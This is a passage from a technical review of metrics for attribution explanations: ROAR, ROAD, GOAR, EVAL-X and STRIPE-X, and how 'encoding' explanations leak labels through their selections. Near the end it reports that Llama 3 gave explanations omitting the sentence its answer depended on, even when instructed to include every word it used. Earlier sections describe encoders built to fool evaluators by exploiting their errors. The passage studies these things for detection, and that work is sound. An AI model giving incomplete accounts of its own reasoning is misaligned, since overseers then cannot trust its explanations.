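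Smoothness also predicts how unprocessed maps score. Song's team measured smoothness by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar attribution scores. Across attribution methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82 to 95 percent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. This correlation would also appear if better methods produced smoother maps, so it is weaker evidence than the result with random rectangles.

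Despite the inequality, an improvement from blurring may be deserved. The inequality limits the information in a map, but a metric uses only the pixels above a cut-off, and blurring can improve that selection. If a map is noisy and importance varies smoothly across an object, averaging neighbouring scores will cancel some of the noise and pick out the right region more reliably. ROAR cannot distinguish this case from one where the patches just destroy more of the image, so Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the score.

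Researchers still use both metrics. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 and ROAD on ImageNet to test a variant of integrated gradients that introduces an image's broad structure before its fine detail. The paper used ROAD to guard against mask leakage. The new variant scored best on all three networks tested, and a method that moves from a blurred image to a sharp one came second each time.

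Kim's team describe their maps as cleaner and less noisy than those of other methods. Both metrics tend to favour such maps anyway, so part of the lead may come from smoothness. The team could check this by blurring the competing maps before scoring them. They also say they used "a fixed imputer" for ROAD. If this means a constant fill value, the test lacked the imputation that distinguishes ROAD from deletion.

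### Moving an image instead of deleting pixels

Park and colleagues object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and by a negligible amount in the third. One attribution method gives these pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, which match the real differences. Another gives 2, 1 and 0. The retrained model can tell the images apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so its accuracy falls only after both are removed. Both methods rank those two pixels above the third, so they get the same score.

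The ROAR score also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. If we rotated the coordinates so that the two images differed along only one axis, removing a single number would make them indistinguishable. The score would change even though the images and the model's task stayed the same.

Their alternative, geometric remove-and-retrain (GOAR), treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the image:

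1. Compute the attribution v for each image x.
2. Subtract a multiple of v from x, so that the image gradually loses whatever v represents.
3. Add a little noise to the result and clean it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones.
4. Retrain a classifier on these images and count how many it has misclassified at this strength or any lower one.

The third step guards against another leak. Subtracting v can leave a faint, unnatural pattern in the image, and a retrained model can learn to predict the class from it. When Park's team skipped this step, every attribution method scored worse than a random direction. The fourth step needs the running count because an image that moves too far can go past the other class and become easy to recognise again.

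GOAR can detect differences that ROAR misses. In one test, the data had 64 features, each with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a few features were enough to identify the class. Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the correct direction. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR's scores worsened as the noise increased.

They also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes its correct attributions from interpretable models such as logistic regression. On two real tabular datasets and a synthetic one, they correlated GOAR and ROAR scores with six measures of agreement with the correct attributions. GOAR's correlations were between 0.53 and 1.00 in 17 of the 18 cases. ROAR's were negative in all 18, so it tended to score worse attributions higher.

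GOAR may have an advantage in this test. The correct answer for a logistic regression is its list of coefficients, which is also the direction that changes its output fastest. GOAR moves inputs along the attribution, so it gives higher scores to attributions that point in this direction. The test is good evidence that GOAR can identify such a direction, but weaker evidence that it can evaluate explanations of large networks, where the correct answer may not be a direction.

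GOAR needs a diffusion model for each dataset, and processing CIFAR-10 adds three to four minutes to the retraining time. Smooth traces of the subtracted pattern can remain after the cleaning. Park's team accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them. GOAR also does not directly apply to explainers like L2X, which output a set of features without a direction to move in.

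### Why ROAR misses some encoding

The problems above all concern how ROAR alters the image. Even if the alteration were perfect, ROAR would still miss some encoding explanations, because it checks only whether the features outside the explanation predict the label. Puli and colleagues call a metric a weak detector if no encoding explanation can reach the metric's best possible score, and they prove that ROAR is not a weak detector.

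Their proof uses the coin example, in which c decides whether y follows a or b. The marginal encoder shows only the coin that y follows, and ROAR removes it:

- When c is 1, the new model sees b and c. The label depends only on a, so b is useless.
- When c is 0, the new model sees a and c. The label depends only on b, so a is useless.

The value of c alone doesn't help either, so the new model can only guess, and the encoder gets the best possible score. Although the control-flow feature stays in the input throughout the test, ROAR cannot show that the explanation should have included it.

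A position-based encoder scores poorly under ROAR because the retrained model stays accurate. In the pneumonia example, removing the patient's height or hair colour leaves all the symptoms and lab results in place, so the new model can still make the diagnosis from them. It can also use the code itself, since the diagnosis can be inferred from whether height or hair colour is missing.

Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in their images of cats and dogs, where colour is the control-flow feature. The score here is the new model's average loss, so higher is better, and 0.69 is the loss from guessing.

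| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | ROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that sets the label | No | 0.69 |
| Only the photograph that sets the label (marginal) | Yes | 0.69 |
| A patch chosen to support the prediction (prediction-based) | Yes | 0.69 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 |
| A patch whose position signals the class (position-based) | Yes | 0.51 |

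Two of the encoders tie with the ideal explanation and beat an honest but incomplete one. The position-based encoder comes last because it leaves the useful features in the input, which ROAR would penalize in any explanation, and not because ROAR detected its code. A model that had learned to infer the class from the position of the blank patch would have had a loss near zero, so the retrained model apparently relied mostly on the remaining patches.

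As with EST, an explanation that includes the entire input always gets the best score, so ROAR scores are comparable only between explanations of the same size.

Puli and colleagues extend their proof to FRESH, a method for text that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020. Puli and colleagues say that FRESH, like ROAR, predicts the label from the words outside the explanation, but deletes the selected words instead of masking them. The proof then works the same way, because the remaining text still contains no information about the label.

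FRESH may instead train a new classifier on the selected words alone, which would make it a form of keep-and-retrain. The argument about the leftover features would then no longer apply, but the marginal encoder would still get the best possible score. In the coin example, the new classifier could predict that y equals the shown coin without knowing which coin it was, and this would be as accurate as any prediction made from all three coins.

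## Evaluators trained on random subsets of features

ROAR retrains a model on an explainer's masks, so the model can learn the explainer's code. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to prevent this by training the evaluator on random masks and using the explainer's selections only for scoring. EVAL-X exposed L2X's one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits, but some encoding explanations still score well under it.

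### How EVAL-X works

During training, a fair coin toss for each feature decides whether the evaluator sees it. The evaluator q then predicts the label from the visible features, and training maximises the average of

log q(y | m(x, r))

where r is the random mask and m(x, r) is the masked input. Once trained, the evaluator receives the features that an explainer selected. The score is either its accuracy or the average log-probability it gives to the correct label. The same evaluator can score any number of explainers.

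The coin tosses are unrelated to the input and its label, so the evaluator cannot learn to predict the class from the mask itself. With D features there are 2^D possible masks, all equally likely. Training therefore averages over 2^D prediction problems, one for each set of features R. The best solution to each is F(y | x_R), the true distribution of the label given those features' values. Jethani proves that an evaluator with the best possible training score gives exactly these distributions. The labels can also be a model's outputs, and the score then applies to explanations of that model.

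A real evaluator only approximates these distributions. To see how closely, Jethani's team used their synthetic datasets S1, S2 and S3, which have eleven features and therefore only 2,048 possible feature sets. They trained a separate model for every set and scored each explanation with the model for its feature set, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X's scores were lower than those of the separate models by 0.01 to 0.03 on S1 and by at most 0.005 on S2 and S3.

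REAL-X scored highest on all three datasets with both EVAL-X and the separate models. On S1, L2X scored slightly higher than INVASE with EVAL-X (0.742 against 0.740) but lower with the separate models (0.759 against 0.767). Small differences in EVAL-X scores are therefore weak evidence that one explainer is better than another.

### REAL-X and the chest X-rays

REAL-X uses the same kind of evaluator to produce explanations. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector looks for the features s that maximise

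log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s|

where |s| is the number of selected features. This resembles the objective of INVASE, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so the selector gains nothing from using a code. Training the predictor first or alongside the selector made almost no difference to the results.

On the synthetic data, REAL-X found 94 to 98 percent of the relevant features, compared with 76 to 86 percent for the three jointly trained methods. But up to 10.7 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1 percent for INVASE.

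Jethani's team also tested the four explainers on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, so a useful explanation should show the edges of both. The explainers selected square blocks of pixels. A model given the full images was 78.0 percent accurate on the 300 test images.

Two radiologists then looked at the selections for 50 of the test images, shown in random order. They ranked the four explainers by whether the selections gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed and 1 as the best rank.

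| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X | Average rank by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |

With 300 test images, the margin of error is about six points, so the three jointly trained methods did no better than guessing under EVAL-X, although the results from their own predictors did not show this.

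REAL-X has an advantage under EVAL-X because it trains against an evaluator of the same kind. The radiologists' ranking doesn't have this bias, so it is useful additional evidence, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Two encoders that pass the test

Jethani and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp drop from the accuracy of an explainer's own predictor to the explainer's accuracy under EVAL-X, like the one for L2X on the digits. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as encoding if it is generated from the predicted label with no other access to the model. They built two encoders to test whether encoding always causes such a drop, and set the cutoff for detection at 10 percentage points.

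Both encoders explain a movie review classifier that is 92.5 percent accurate on full reviews. Given that accuracy, an encoder is not detected if EVAL-X is more than 82.5 percent accurate on the encoder's explanations.

One encoder counts how often each word occurs in the positive and the negative training reviews. In a new review, it highlights the words with the highest ratio of frequency under the classifier's predicted label to frequency under the other label. For example, if the prediction is negative, a word eight times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones ranks above a word twice as common.

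| Words highlighted | Accuracy under EVAL-X | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 77.6% | Yes |
| 10 | 83.7% | No |
| 20 | 89.4% | No |
| 50 | 91.7% | No |
| 100 | 92.4% | No |

These are averages over five evaluators trained from different random starts. With 10 words, accuracy varied by about five points between evaluators, so some would have detected the encoder. With 100 words, EVAL-X was practically as accurate as the classifier was on full reviews.

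The other encoder queries the evaluator. Someone who has the evaluator's weights can try the words of a review one at a time until one makes the evaluator output the classifier's prediction. Highlighting only that word gives EVAL-X the same accuracy as the classifier, whatever the word means.

Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because anyone with the training data can train similar evaluators. Hsia's team trained four copies from different random starts and chose words by majority vote among them. On the resulting one-word explanations, the real evaluator was 84.0 percent accurate, compared with 89.0 percent for the encoder, a drop well within the cutoff. The evaluator's accuracy fell to 80.0 percent with 10 words, low enough to count as detection, but rose to 83.0 percent with 50 words and 91.0 percent with 100. Attacks based on a single copy were less reliable, and their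 success varied widely between evaluators.

The word-frequency encoder mostly highlights real evidence. If a word is common in negative reviews and rare in positive ones, an evaluator should treat it as a sign of a negative review. But the encoder chooses words after the verdict is settled and leaves out those that suggest the opposite verdict, as in prediction-based encoding. The query encoder doesn't need real evidence, because it looks for words that the evaluator misreads.

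### Why the best possible score rules out encoding

Hsia's results seem to conflict with a theorem by Puli and colleagues, who prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector, meaning that no encoding explanation can reach its best possible score. The theorem assumes that the evaluator is exact and that an explainer's score is the average of log P(y | x_v).

Showing the whole input gives the average of log P(y | x), and no selection can do better. The amount by which an explainer falls short is the average over all inputs of

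D(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_v))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. An explainer with the best possible score must therefore satisfy P(y | x_v) = P(y | x) for practically every input.

Now consider all the inputs that receive one particular explanation. They share the selection v and the values x_v, so the label has the same distribution, P(y | x_v), for each of them. It must then have that distribution for the group as a whole:

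P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) = P(y | x_v)

Knowing that the explainer selected v adds nothing to the values, so the explainer does not encode.

### What a limit on length changes

The theorem covers only explanations with the best possible score. The coin example, in which c decides whether y copies a or b with probability 0.9, shows what can happen below it. We can compute the scores exactly with natural logarithms, which give values in nats:

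- The ideal explanation shows c and the coin that y copies. The evaluator gives probability 0.9 to the likelier label, so the score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33.
- The encoder shows only the coin that y copies. The label matches that coin 90 percent of the time, but the evaluator gives the match a probability of only 0.7, so the score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44.
- An explainer that always shows a gets the same probability of 0.7, but the label matches only 70 percent of the time. The score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61.
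- An explainer that always shows c leaves the evaluator guessing, so the score is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

| What the explainer shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X log-probability | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that y copies | No | −0.33 | 90% |
| The coin that y copies | Yes | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 50% |

The encoder scores 0.12 below the ideal explanation, as the theorem requires, but above both non-encoding explanations that show one coin. Puli and colleagues call a metric a strong detector if it scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

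The encoder loses 0.12 because the evaluator cannot use the information in the selection. Always showing coin *a* loses more, 0.29, because half the time that coin has no effect on the label. EVAL-X measures how well the shown values predict the label, and the encoder shows the more useful value.

If explanations may contain only one feature, the ideal explanation is excluded, and Puli's team prove that the encoder then scores highest of the remaining explainers. With a limit of two features, the ideal explanation is allowed again and the encoder can no longer score highest. The guarantee therefore depends on whether some permitted explanation predicts the label as well as the full input does. This condition is hard to meet for images and text, where a short selection usually loses some information.

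A penalty on length can have the same effect as a strict limit. In the coin example, adding c to the encoder's explanation raises the score by 0.12 but incurs a penalty of λ under REAL-X's objective. The encoder's explanation therefore scores higher than the ideal one whenever λ is above 0.12. Once λ exceeds 0.25, an empty explanation scores higher than both.

This explains why REAL-X itself produced encoding explanations when it could keep only one feature. Puli's team computed the highest-scoring feature for every possible input in their simulated coin data instead of training a selector, so poor training cannot explain the result. REAL-X prevents its predictor from learning a code, but a reader can still learn something from which features were selected that their values do not show.

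The same distinction resolves a disagreement about whether REAL-X is safe. Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of information leakage, meaning that its predictor cannot exploit which features are hidden. Oosterhuis and colleagues consider what the selection itself reveals, and argue that random masks help but do not solve the underlying problem. They prove that a selection reveals nothing about the label or the hidden features only if its probability depends on the selected values alone. REAL-X's selector reads the whole input, and nothing in its training enforces this condition.

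### How the theorem and the attacks fit together

Hsia's encoders do not contradict the theorem, because the test used on them differs from the one in the proof. The encoders' test measures accuracy, accepts any score above a cutoff and relies on a trained evaluator.

Accuracy depends only on which label the evaluator considers most likely. In the coin example, the evaluator is 90 percent accurate with both the encoder and the ideal explanation, though it is much less confident with the encoder. Accuracy is therefore not even a weak detector. On simulated data, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations tied with the best explanation on both accuracy and AUROC.

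Log-probability might have penalized the word-frequency encoder for the opposite reason. Its one-sided selections could make the evaluator too confident, which lowers the score sharply when the classifier is wrong. Suppose an evaluator agrees with the classifier on every review and is right 92.5 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent confident each time, its average log-probability is −0.35, compared with −0.27 if it is 92.5 percent confident. Hsia's team reported accuracy and AUROC, so we don't know whether their encoder would have lost points this way.

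The cutoff also lets through explanations that score well below the best possible. INVASE often left out the control-flow feature on S1, but it would pass because its drop was only 4.5 points. Lowering the cutoff would catch more such cases, but it would also flag explainers whose scores fell because of the evaluator's mistakes. REAL-X's accuracy on the digits fell by 7.1 points.

### When the evaluator is wrong

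The query encoder depends entirely on the evaluator's errors, and Puli and colleagues show how badly such errors can distort a score. In their example, the label is 1 if two coins differ and 0 if they match, and two other features are pure noise. A badly fitted evaluator might always predict 1 from the first noise feature alone and always predict 0 from the second alone. An explainer can then show the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0, which earns a log-probability of 0, the best possible score. With an exact evaluator, the same explainer would score −0.69.

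An explainer can exploit an evaluator's errors without anyone intending it. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective, so if both were exact, they would give identical predictions for the same selection. On the digits, however, their accuracy differed by 7.1 points. The selector probably learned to choose pixels that exploited its own predictor's mistakes, which the separately trained EVAL-X did not fully share. Scoring an explainer with the evaluator it trained against would therefore overstate its quality.

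Errors can also make good explanations harder to distinguish from encoding ones. The table shows the EVAL-X scores that Puli's team measured on their images of cats and dogs, where a colour determines which of two photographs sets the label. The last column gives the scores we would expect if the evaluator recognised every animal and cats and dogs were equally common.

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | Measured score | Score with perfect recognition |
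|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that sets the label | No | −0.34 | 0 |
| Only the photograph that sets the label (marginal) | Yes | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| A patch chosen to support the prediction (prediction-based) | Yes | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| A patch whose position signals the class (position-based) | Yes | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The value −0.29 is ln 0.75, where 0.75 is the probability that the label is "dog" when only a photograph of a dog is visible. There is a 50 percent chance that the visible photograph sets the label, and a 25 percent chance that the hidden one sets it and also shows a dog. With perfect recognition, the ideal explanation would score 0.29 higher than the marginal encoder. The measured difference was 0.07, because the evaluator often did not distinguish cats from dogs reliably, even when the visible features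 contained all the necessary information.

The evaluator may also be inaccurate on very short explanations. A digit image has 784 pixels, so fair coin tosses nearly always leave between about 350 and 430 of them visible. The evaluator is almost never trained on an image with one visible pixel, which makes L2X's explanations out-of-distribution for it. L2X's score of 11.4 percent may therefore misestimate what one pixel's value reveals, although a single brightness value could hardly identify ten digits with 96 percent accuracy. Drawing the number of visible features at random before choosing which ones to show would train the evaluator on selections of every size.

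Ellinson and colleagues make a related objection to REAL-X. Its predictor has to handle arbitrary subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added. A larger network may help, but no network can be trained on more than a tiny fraction of the subsets of a photograph's features.

Some errors can be detected. In a later study of clinical data, Jethani and colleagues confirmed that their evaluator matched the original model on complete inputs. This is a sensible minimum, but it covers only one of the possible subsets. Their distribution-aware explainers provided another check, because they should never beat the full input on average.

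Puli and colleagues recommend choosing between evaluators by their log-probability on held-out data with random subsets of features. This measures average quality, but an explainer that searches for mistakes needs only a few subsets on which the evaluator is wrong. Repeating the evaluation with several independently trained evaluators would expose explanations that depend on one evaluator's quirks, but not those that exploit mistakes all the evaluators share. Hsia's copies worked because evaluators trained on the same data share many mistakes.

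## Adding a penalty for encoding to the score

EVAL-X measures only how well the shown values predict the label, so in the coin example it ranks the encoder above two explainers that do not encode. Puli and colleagues correct this by subtracting a penalty for what the selection reveals beyond those values. They call the new score STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

Here φ is the penalty and α is a positive number that sets its weight. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath describe what appears to be the same score in *Demystifying Encoding* and call it DET-X.

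### How the penalty works

The penalty measures how strongly the label y depends on E_v, the indicator that the explainer selected the set v, once we know the selected values x_v:

φ = the average over explanations of I(E_v; y | x_v)

where I is mutual information. For each explanation, this term covers all the inputs that share the shown values, including those for which the explainer selected something else. Puli and colleagues prove that φ is zero if the explainer does not encode and positive if it does.

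In the coin example, the encoder shows only the coin that y copies. Suppose it shows a = 1. Among all inputs with a = 1, the encoder selects a half the time. Learning the label changes these odds. If y is 1, the probability that the encoder selected a rises to 0.64, and if y is 0, it falls to 0.17. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original 50 percent is 0.041 nats in the first case and 0.243 in the second. Given a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, so the average is

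0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.243 ≈ 0.10 nats.

The other three explanations (a = 0, b = 1 and b = 0) give the same figure by symmetry, so φ is about 0.10.

On real data, Puli's team estimate these probabilities with a second classifier, which predicts whether the explainer selected v. Its inputs are the selected values and either the label or a blank, and it trains on every example both ways. If the label changes the classifier's predictions, the selection must carry information about the label. The team measure this change as a divergence and average it over labels drawn from the EVAL-X evaluator. In practice, one network covers all the selections by predicting which one the explainer made.

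STRIPE-X takes more computation than EVAL-X because its second classifier has to learn each explainer's choices separately. The team also describe an alternative that avoids this. A generative model fills in the hidden features many times, given the shown values and a label, and the explainer then runs on each completed input. This method requires a good generative model of the data, and the team did not use the method in their experiments.

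### Why a large enough weight works

The table shows how α affects the ranking in the coin example.

| What the explainer shows | Encoding? | φ | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 1 | STRIPE-X, α = 2 | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that y copies | No | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always a | No | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
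| The coin that y copies | Yes | 0.10 | −0.44 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −2.48 |

The encoder scores below "always a" once α exceeds about 1.7, and below the useless "always c" once α exceeds about 2.5. Above this second threshold, every non-encoding explainer in the table scores higher than the encoder, as strong detection requires.

The general proof compares the scores of both kinds of explainer with a fixed value, −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before we see any features. For two equally common classes, −H(y) is −0.69.

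An explainer that does not encode receives no penalty. Its EVAL-X score is at least −H(y), because the evaluator's probabilities are correct for the inputs that receive each explanation, and correct probabilities score at least as well on average as ignoring the features. An encoder's EVAL-X score is at most −H(y | x), the score for showing the whole input. The difference between these two limits is I(x; y), the information that the whole input carries about the label. If the penalty αφ is larger than this difference, the encoder's penalized score must be lower than that of any explainer that does not encode.

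In the coin example, the distance is 0.37, so the proof guarantees the right order for α above 0.37/0.10, or about 3.6. The order is already right for α above 2.5, because the encoder's EVAL-X score is below the upper limit.

The line also lets researchers test a single explainer without comparing it to others. If the estimates are accurate, a STRIPE-X score below −H(y) means that the explainer encodes. A score above the line doesn't rule out encoding, because α may be too small.

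How large α has to be depends on the encoder. The proof shows that a large enough α exists for any given encoder, but strong detection requires a single metric that works for all of them. If there are finitely many possible inputs, there are also finitely many explainers, so some α is large enough for every encoder. With continuous inputs, φ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed α is large enough for every encoder.

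### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues used α = 20 in all their experiments. In the first experiment, which used simulated coins, all three kinds of encoder had STRIPE-X scores below −0.69, lower than an explainer that always showed the same coin (about −0.6). The same happened on a version of the data with continuous features.

The image experiment used the cat and dog pictures in which a colour determines whether the top or bottom photograph sets the label. The team trained the evaluator and the second classifier on 8,000 of these images and computed the scores on another 10,000. The last column of the table shows the estimated φ, which is the difference between the two scores divided by 20.

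| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that sets the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.00 |
| Only the photograph that sets the label (marginal) | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.02 |
| A patch chosen to support the prediction (prediction-based) | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.04 |
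| A patch whose position signals the class (position-based) | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.26 |

STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explainers above all three encoders, but EVAL-X does not. STRIPE-X also correctly ranks REAL-X's one-patch explanations, which match the marginal encoder's, below those of the non-encoding explainers.

The correct ranking is partly built into the choice of α, because the team justify α = 20 by the fact that it ranked the known encoders below the known non-encoding explainers. With α = 5, the marginal encoder would have scored about −0.53 and still beaten the fixed photograph.

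The estimates of φ are also much too low. We can calculate the true value for the marginal encoder if half of the photographs show dogs and the colour is independent of the animals. When the top patch shows a dog, the label is certain to be "dog" if the encoder selected that patch and has a 0.5 probability of being "dog" if it did not. This gives a φ of 0.22, about nine times the estimate. The position-based encoder's selection reveals the class completely, so its φ should be 0.69 instead of 0.26.

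Poor image recognition could explain the marginal encoder's low estimate. The encoder's selection depends only on the colour, which helps predict the label only if the classifier also recognises the animal in the visible patch. A classifier that cannot tell cats from dogs would therefore find no link between the selection and the label, and would estimate φ as zero. With the true value of φ, any α above about 2 would have been enough, so the large weight mostly compensated for a weak classifier.

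A large weight also magnifies errors in the scores of explainers that don't encode. The estimate of φ is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so random errors in the second classifier always lower the score instead of cancelling out. The ideal explanation lost only 0.04 in this experiment. But if the classifier had overestimated its φ by 0.018, this explanation would have fallen below the line and counted as encoding, even though it is the best in the table. The real encoder in the third row had an estimated φ of 0.023, only slightly larger than that error. Puli's team acknowledge this trade-off and suggest better-calibrated models as one way to reduce errors.

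### Codes spread over many selections

Even with perfect estimates, an encoder can keep φ small by using many interchangeable selections. Suppose the input contains 100 identical copies of coin a and 100 of coin b. The encoder still shows the coin whose value y takes, but it uses unrelated noise in the input to choose which of that coin's 100 copies to show.

A reader learns exactly as much as before, because any copy of a still reveals that c is 1. But the encoder now selects each copy of a for only one input in 200. φ measures how much we learn about the label from whether the encoder selected one exact copy. It almost never does, so φ falls from 0.10 to 0.0006. With α = 20, the encoder scores −0.45 and again beats "always a" at −0.61. α would have to exceed about 430 to put the encoder below the line.

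Neighbouring pixels are often near copies of each other, and a long review usually contains several words that express the same opinion. An explainer that keeps 10 words out of several hundred will rarely select the same set of positions twice. Hsia's word-frequency encoder, which EVAL-X failed to detect with 10 or more words, makes such selections. Puli's team did not test STRIPE-X on this encoder, and their own experiments had too few possible selections for the problem to arise.

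A different penalty would avoid most of this. The divergence D(P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ‖ P(y | x_v)) compares what a reader can infer from the explanation with what they could infer from the values alone. It is 0.12 nats in the coin example, with or without the copies. It equals the gap between the log-probability of a predictor trained on the explanations (−0.33) and the EVAL-X score (−0.44), so it is a log-probability version of the drop in accuracy that Jethani and colleagues suggested looking for. But someone has to train that predictor well, because a poor one would miss the code.

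### Explanations chosen by a language model

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They generated 10,000 short film reviews from a template. The first sentence of each review uses one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. The second sentence either confirms this ("that is it") or swaps the adjectives. The second sentence is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

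The team asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that mattered. To discourage encoding, they instructed the model in the prompt to include all the words it had looked at.

In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow". When the second sentence confirmed this, Llama 3 gave only "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model gave only "resplendent". Its choice depended on the second sentence, which neither explanation included. On over 70 percent of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence needed to identify that adjective.

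The EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above the line at −0.69, so EVAL-X alone would not have raised an alarm. The estimated φ was 0.114, which gives

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78.

This result is much less sensitive to α than the result for the marginal encoder on the images. Any α above about 1.7 would have put Llama 3's score below the line. With α = 20, the true φ would have to be less than a tenth of the estimate for the score to rise above the line.

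It is less clear how far the result applies to language models in general. The team calculated the score only for the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. They also wrote the template, including the control-flow sentence, so they knew what kind of omission to expect. Ordinary reviews rarely depend on a single sentence in this way, and they would produce far more than five selections.

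The prompt may also have contributed to the problem, because it called for all the words the model had looked at but also for "as few words as possible". A limit on length encourages explainers to drop control-flow features, as REAL-X did when it could keep only one. The prompt included two worked examples of the reasoning, but neither showed a complete list of words. Puli and colleagues accurately describe the result as encoding that occurred despite instructions to avoid it, but the instructions conflicted. They suggest that a wider search over prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X, might produce better explanations.

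### When a useless explanation should rank higher

With α = 20, an explainer that always shows c scores −0.69 in the coin example and the encoder scores −2.48, although the coin the encoder shows predicts the label far better. Strong detection requires the encoder to score lower, however helpful it is.

The order makes sense when people will take the shown values at face value, as the clinician does when looking up past patients with the same readings, or when they want to learn what the label depends on.

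Puli's team also describe a case in which developers use a large model's explanations to train a smaller one. If the explanations leave out the sentence that reverses the adjectives, the smaller model may learn to ignore that sentence.

If the only aim is to help people guess the label from a very short explanation, the order is wrong. A strict limit on length makes the conflict worse. When explanations in the coin example can contain only one feature, the best non-encoding choice is to show the same coin every time, either a or b, which scores −0.61. Like the encoder, this choice doesn't reveal that c matters, but it does give readers the right amount of confidence in their guesses.

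Reporting EVAL-X and φ separately avoids choosing α. The encoder would have a score of −0.44 with a penalty of 0.10, and "always c" would have −0.69 with no penalty. Users could rule out explainers above a certain φ and rank the rest by EVAL-X, or accept some encoding in return for more useful explanations. Either way, they should compare explanations of similar length, because both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X give their best possible score to an explanation that shows the whole input.

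### Preventing encoding instead of scoring it

Independent tests of STRIPE-X are hard to find. Puli's team propose training explainers to maximise STRIPE-X, but this would require updating the second classifier whenever the explainer changed. The explainer could also learn to exploit that classifier's mistakes or spread its code over many selections.

Two recent approaches try to stop encoding during training. Ellinson and colleagues, who do not cite Puli's work, fill hidden features with random draws. They judge success by how often an explainer finds the control-flow feature in synthetic data. Their explainer and REAL-X typically found it 100 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for INVASE and 58 percent for L2X. REAL-X could choose how many features to keep in this test, but not in Puli's one-feature experiments.

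They also measured how much of INVASE's error came from this one omission. INVASE found 83 to 90 percent of the relevant features on the three datasets with a control-flow feature. When the team added that feature to its explanations by hand, the figure rose to at least 99.8 percent. This test shows the damage more directly than any STRIPE-X score, but it requires knowing the correct answer.

However, preventing encoding did not guarantee accurate explanations. One test used real credit card records with artificial labels, and many of the features were highly correlated. In the tasks with a control-flow feature, 28 to 39 percent of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. STRIPE-X would not necessarily penalize these features either, because irrelevant features may not encode anything.

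*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* trains the predictor against an attacker. The attacker can also serve as a check for encoding that doesn't need known answers. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews and make the predictor classify those reviews as positive.

A successful attack does not prove that the explainer uses a code, because a positive review may contain some genuine criticism. The check also requires a predictor that was trained together with the explainer, so it cannot be used on LIME, whereas STRIPE-X can score any method that outputs a set of features.

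None of these approaches accounts for labels encoded in the importance scores themselves. Jethani and colleagues point out that, for each input, a network could learn to output the coefficients of a simple linear model like the one LIME fits, and could encode the label in those coefficients. The explanation could then select the same features every time, so φ would be zero.

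## Scores for explanations written in words

A language model can also explain an answer in its own words. STRIPE-X cannot score these free-text explanations because they contain no selected features. Most scores for free-text explanations measure how much they help someone predict an answer.

### Simulatability

As Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, a model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. Let x be a question, ŷ the model's answer and e its explanation. The explanation's effect on simulatability is

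(accuracy at predicting ŷ from x and e) − (accuracy at predicting ŷ from x alone).

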